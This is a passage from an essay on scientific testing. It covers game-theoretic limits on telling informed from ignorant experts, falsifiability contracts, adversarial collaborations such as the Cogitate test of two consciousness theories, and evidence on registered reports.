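Bob also needs to know how Alice will test him. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two binary results, so four possible series, in which the test only has to accept the true theory with probability 3/8. Alice secretly picks one series and rejects Bob's theory if that series occurs and the theory gave it a probability below 5/8. No theory can give that much to more than one series, so for at least one of the four, Bob would pass with probability at most 1/4 if Alice picked it and it occurred. If Alice can guess Bob's odds of announcing each theory, she will pick that series. If Bob can guess her odds of picking each series, he can raise his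 chance of passing to almost 3/8. Keeping the test secret therefore helps Alice, but only as long as Bob can't predict it.

### Falsifiable theories from people who know nothing

Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) showed in *Falsifiability* that Alice can't keep Bob out by insisting on a theory that could turn out to be false either, as Popper might have advised. For the urn with 20 colours, Alice now asks Bob to name a colour that she will not draw. She pays him £6 for his theory and charges him £100 if that colour comes up.

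An informed Bob names the least likely colour. In the worst case, all 20 colours are equally likely, and he expects to lose £5 in penalties but still come out £1 ahead. Alice can't pay much less without putting off some informed experts. But a Bob who knows nothing can name a colour at random and also expect to gain £1, whatever is in the urn.

With more data Bob does even better. Suppose Alice tosses a coin for ever and demands a theory that always rules out something in the future. Bob writes down a random series of ten results and predicts that the first ten tosses won't match it. He does the same for the next 11 tosses, the next 12, and so on. His chance of ever being wrong is 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + ..., which adds up to 1/512. This holds whether the coin is fair, bent or controlled by someone who wants Bob to fail, provided that they haven't seen his list. He can make the risk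 as small as he likes by starting with a longer series, so he will accept the contract however large the penalty is.

Popper had an answer to this, because he wanted theories to be bold as well as falsifiable. By his own measure of severity, a test of Bob's claim about the first ten tosses scores about 1.001, where 1 means that passing is no evidence. But that measure depends on how probable the outcome was given what everyone already knew, and Alice knows nothing about the process. The result is a serious objection to using falsifiability alone to recognise science, but a weaker objection to severe testing by people who know the subject.

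Olszewski and Sandroni also found some support for Popper. They compared contracts that pay an expert when the data fit his theory with contracts that charge him when they don't. If payments in the distant future are small, no contract that pays for a good fit attracts every informed expert while deterring the ignorant ones. Some contracts that charge for a bad fit do both.

Alice pays Bob £10 for a theory about the colours of the swans she will see. She then uses his theory to choose a number m, large enough that the theory gives a probability of at most 5% to seeing m or more white swans and then a swan of another colour. If that happens, Bob pays her £100. An informed Bob expects to pay at most £5, so he accepts. If Bob is ignorant, some number exceeds m for at least 90% of the theories he might announce. If the first black swan appears just after that many white ones, he will very probably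 have to pay. If he judges the contract by its worst case, he will refuse it.

This contract works only because Alice never stops watching, and it catches Bob on only one kind of series. It is more useful as evidence that refutation and agreement differ in principle than as a model for a laboratory.

### What helps the tester

Alice's problem comes from her promise to accept the truth, whatever it is. If she can rule out some theories beforehand, the argument can fail at its second step, because the average of several processes may no longer be a theory Bob is allowed to announce. Suppose she knows that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. She tosses it 100 times and accepts "80%" if more than half are heads, and "20%" otherwise. The true theory will pass almost every time, but an ignorant Bob can only guess, so he will fail about half the time.

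She can also allow a great many theories if she compares each one with a fixed reference, such as the theory that every toss is fair. Bob's theory must differ enough from the reference, and it passes if it makes the results at least 20 times as probable as the reference does. If 16 of 20 tosses are heads, the theory "80% heads" makes the series about 47 times as probable as a fair coin does. If ten are heads, the ratio is about 0.01.

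When the tosses are fair, this ratio is a fair bet, like the score in the POPPER program. No theory therefore has more than a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, and choosing between theories at random can't improve on that. So there must be some series on which an ignorant Bob will very probably fail. The drawback is that Alice turns away an expert who correctly says that the coin is fair.

A rival expert can take the place of the reference. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that if one of two experts knows the true process, a test based on the same kind of ratio can identify that expert after a fixed number of results, unless their forecasts were nearly the same almost all the time. If Carol knows the truth, the ratio of Bob's probabilities to hers behaves like the money in a fair bet, so it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Bob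 can't prepare for Carol's theory as he could for a test that Alice has announced, because her theory depends on what the process really is.

This is the best theoretical argument for letting rivals test each other. It fits Lakatos's view that a test involves at least two theories, and it doesn't require Carol to be hostile, because she only has to state her own forecasts. But if neither expert knows the truth, one of them can still win the test, and that would show only that the winner's theory did better than the other.

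Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, rescue Popper's criterion in a different way, by letting the informed expert gather more data. In their example there are two possible outcomes, and Bob has to name the one that won't happen. He receives 250 and pays 600 if he is wrong, so he expects to lose 50 if he guesses at random. An informed expert who thinks the outcomes are equally likely can pay 50 for evidence that is right three-quarters of the time, and then expects to gain 50 (250 − 150 − 50). An expert who already thinks that one outcome has a probability of a third or less expects to gain at least 50 without buying evidence.

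The contract attracts people who can find things out and deters those who can't. This seems closer to how science works, since scientists mostly earn their reputations by doing research rather than by already knowing the answer. But the example relies on ignorant people being cautious. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that if an ignorant Bob is confident in his guesses, and Alice doesn't know what they are, no contract is guaranteed to deter him without also deterring some informed experts.

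Scientists don't choose theories by lottery, and few could calculate the right odds if they wanted to. They also have an easier way to pass the test. In the economists' model, Bob has to submit his theory before any data exist, but a scientist can often look at the data before deciding how to analyse them. The practical reforms are mostly meant to prevent this.

### How adversarial collaboration began

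In the 1980s two psychologists, Miriam Erez and Gary Latham, disagreed about whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, while Latham found that goals set by someone else worked just as well. Edwin Locke, a colleague whom both trusted, mediated while the three designed new experiments, which they published in 1988. Much of the conflict came from how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's had explained the reasons for them, while Erez's had simply told people what to do. Both sets of findings were sound, but both researchers had partly misread what their experiments tested.

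The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later made the method well known as "adversarial collaboration". According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he had become frustrated with debates in which each side cited the evidence that suited it and ignored the rest. He proposed instead that the two sides identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the disagreement, jointly gather that evidence and publish it whoever turns out to be right. An early example was his work on regret with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, which they published in 1998 as "a debate and partial resolution".

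### Two theories of consciousness

The largest project of this kind so far concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a single whole. IIT's supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a leading role. The broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

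Supporters of both theories met at the Allen Institute in Seattle in 2018 to look for predictions on which they differed. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, set out the predictions each side had committed to and hoped for "decisive evidence". The consortium, Cogitate, reported its first experiment in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

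The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to watch for two particular pictures, for example one face and one object, which made the letters irrelevant to the task in that part of the experiment. Both theories are about what people experience, whatever they are looking out for, so their predictions had to hold for the irrelevant pictures too.

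The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways, because each has different weaknesses. They scanned 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where blood flow changes but is slow. They recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but less exact about location. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These electrodes are fast and exact but cover only parts of the brain.

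Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG they used a third of the data to settle the methods of analysis, and tested the predictions on the rest. The two sides had agreed on three predictions and on what would count as failing them:

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | The back revealed the type of picture and its orientation. The prefrontal cortex revealed the type, but hardly anything about orientation |
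| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the picture is there | Short prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | At the back, information about type lasted but information about orientation did not. The prefrontal burst came only when the picture appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Neither, on the measure agreed beforehand |

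The first question was mainly a test of GNWT, because the two sides had agreed that it wasn't critical for IIT. Programs trained on recordings from implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using signals from the back of the brain and about 70% using signals from the prefrontal cortex. Chance was 50%. They could also tell which way a face was pointing with about 95% accuracy using signals from the back of the brain, but did no better than chance (33%) using prefrontal signals. Prefrontal MEG signals gave 35% accuracy, a trace of information that may have leaked from the back of the brain. Participants could plainly see which way the faces were pointing, so this is a problem for GNWT if the workspace didn't contain that information.

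The missing second burst was the most serious failure for GNWT. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none responded in the predicted way both when it appeared and when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so it could have detected prefrontal bursts if there had been any.

IIT's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony. Areas that specialise in faces or objects synchronised with the earliest visual areas only briefly and at the wrong frequencies. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against GNWT, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Analysis with a different measure, which the two sides had not agreed on beforehand, showed the brief prefrontal links that GNWT predicts.

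IIT met the agreed criteria on how long activity lasts, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the picture stayed on the screen. This result only weakly supports IIT, because neuroscientists already knew that the back of the brain processes images in detail and would expect to find information about pictures there whether or not IIT was true. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment couldn't compare conscious with unconscious perception. Ferrante and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they were trying to challenge the theories. If a theory's signal is missing when people see a picture clearly, its supporters can't blame a faint picture. The experiment is therefore better at refuting the theories than at supporting them.

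The consortium followed Lakatos in treating failed predictions as more informative than successful ones, but it didn't declare a winner. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core, and the experiment tested only proposals about which parts of the brain implement it. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged in the paper, supporters could change those proposals and keep the core, which is Duhem's objection again.

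### What the two sides made of it

Supporters of GNWT have published their own reading of the data, and they can argue that the missing burst does not contradict the theory. In the 2023 protocol, Melloni and colleagues wrote that ignition should occur when a picture disappears "if this offset is consciously detected". In 2026 Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including the GNWT theorist Lionel Naccache, wrote in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that the burst is "not a direct prediction" of the theory, because it depends on people consciously noticing that the picture has gone.

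The condition was there from the start, so it is not simply an excuse invented afterwards. But nobody had arranged to check whether participants noticed each picture disappearing, so GNWT's supporters could use the condition to explain away any missing burst. It is also hard to believe that people looking straight at a picture didn't notice when the screen went blank. GNWT's supporters seem to have the weaker case here.

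Another part of the theory has changed. According to the 2023 protocol, the workspace could store a picture silently between the bursts, with activity falling back to its normal level. According to the 2026 one, the workspace actively maintains the information for as long as the person is conscious of it. By Lakatos's standard, this change would count in the theory's favour only if it led to successful new predictions.

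IIT's founder, Giulio Tononi, and its supporter Christof Koch are also authors of the 2026 protocol. The protocol describes the results as favouring IIT on where conscious content is found and how long it lasts, and as partly favouring GNWT on connections between brain areas. This reading is more generous to IIT than the consortium's, because it counts results that many other theories would also have predicted as support for IIT. In 2023, after the consortium had presented early results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

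Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, judge that Cogitate "succeeded methodologically and failed theoretically". The two sides fixed their predictions in advance and the consortium reported the results against them, but no theory has disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes this to different theories making the same predictions. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the brain represents it in a further state. Some of these theories also predict that the prefrontal cortex supplies what we see, and recurrent processing theory also places conscious vision at the back of the brain. Of the ten theories of conscious perception that Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined, six make explicit predictions about the kind of brain signal Cogitate measured, and they read three others as implying one.

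They conclude that a theory gains nothing from a prediction it shares with its rivals. That is good advice for someone who wants their theory to win, but less clearly right for the field. We learn little when a shared prediction succeeds, but when it fails, it counts against several theories at once. In the number box, the most informative question was one that divided the rules evenly.

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* raises a practical objection. Each project takes years and a great deal of money, yet compares only a few of the more than two dozen theories. Supporters may also revise their theories before the results come in.

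A second consortium, Intrepid, is comparing IIT with two other theories and has met another difficulty. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, looking for tests on which every theory predicts something can push researchers towards side issues, where some theories predict nothing without auxiliary assumptions. Supporters of those theories then have little confidence in the prediction and little to lose if it fails. Intrepid plans to combine all its results with Bayes' rule, as *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes. That should make the final comparison depend less on anyone's reading of the results, although somebody still has to specify how strongly each theory predicts each result.

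The 2026 protocol by Gibbons and colleagues addresses one weakness of Cogitate by intervening in the brain instead of only recording from it. The researchers will show pictures or play sounds to macaques and mice while recording from individual nerve cells. On some trials they will disturb the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and light that silences cells in the mice. If GNWT is right, this should affect how much information about the picture or sound can be found in the parietal cortex, further back. If IIT is right, the information should still be there. They will collect data until the results favour one answer by at least ten to one.

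This is a more severe test of the prefrontal cortex's role than Cogitate's, because information can be present in an area that isn't needed for consciousness. The protocol assumes that the animals consciously perceive what they see and hear, and the researchers say they won't treat the results as proof for or against either theory.

### Do the participants change their minds?

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said people just open their minds a little wider.

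Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Opponents can't both be right about that. Some results may have been mixed, and three people who had acted as neutral arbiters thought mixed results were typical. One said that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. But the responses also suggest that people interpret even jointly designed experiments in their own favour.

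The survey reached only people who had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and those who had been proved wrong may have been less willing to reply. It also relied on people's memories of whether they had changed their minds. The true share who change their minds could easily be lower.

Participants were much more positive about the work itself. Most said it was better than their other publications, none said it was worse, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them had reservations. Conflict was rarer than they had feared. Most found the projects harder than ordinary ones, often because the two sides discussed their methods at length, but some thought that having to justify their methods had made the work stronger. One arbiter, who could see which methods each team would have chosen alone, thought those choices would have led to confident, contradictory conclusions.

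Rivals seem to find weaknesses in each other's plans, at least by their own account, but they are much worse at accepting the results. This is less of a problem because the data are public and other scientists, who have less at stake, can draw their own conclusions. Isch and colleagues add that the method suits only some people and some disputes, and that a project needs a trusted arbiter and a written agreement on what everyone predicted.

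### Judging a test before anyone knows the result

Reviewers of an ordinary paper see the results, so they can judge the methods more harshly when they dislike the answer. In a registered report, researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, reviewers criticise the plan, and if the journal accepts it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

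Critics can be as hostile as they like under this arrangement, but they don't know which objections will help their side. The researchers have no reason to hide a failure, since the journal will publish it anyway.

Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. According to *Preregistration in practice*, 44% of the registered reports found support for their hypothesis, while 96% of the ordinary articles did.

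A success rate of 96% is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis in those articles had been correct, studies designed to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect would have found it only about 80% of the time. Some failures must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until something succeeded. These practices may not explain the whole gap, though, because researchers may choose the new format for riskier hypotheses or to repeat earlier studies that they doubt.

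Other comparisons in psychology include studies that researchers registered without having the plan reviewed. These comparisons found smaller gaps, with 64% positive results against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in another. Registration alone may reduce the share of positive results less than registration with reviewers and a promise to publish, but this is uncertain because the studies covered different samples.

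Parapsychology is an unusually clear example because most scientists think the effects it studies don't exist. A parapsychology journal used an early form of registered report decades before *Cortex* did. *Registered reports* found that 8.4% of the statistical tests in the journal's registered papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in its other papers. If there were no real effects, about 5% would be significant by chance. The figure for registered papers is close enough to be consistent with that, but the figure for the other papers is too high.

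Some researchers worry that registered reports produce dull science. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous than ordinary papers on similar topics, and about as novel and creative. The study covered only 29 registered reports, and ratings of creativity are subjective, so the format may still discourage some unusual projects. Registered reports also suit exploration badly, since someone like Du Fay has no hypothesis to register, although researchers may add exploratory analyses if they label them as such.

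Registered reports and adversarial collaborations can offset each other's weaknesses. Reviewers of a registered plan may share the proposer's assumptions, while rivals who design a study together may get a mixed result that journals find unexciting. Isch and colleagues therefore recommend publishing adversarial collaborations as registered reports, so that a journal agrees to publish the study before anyone knows whether the results will favor one side.
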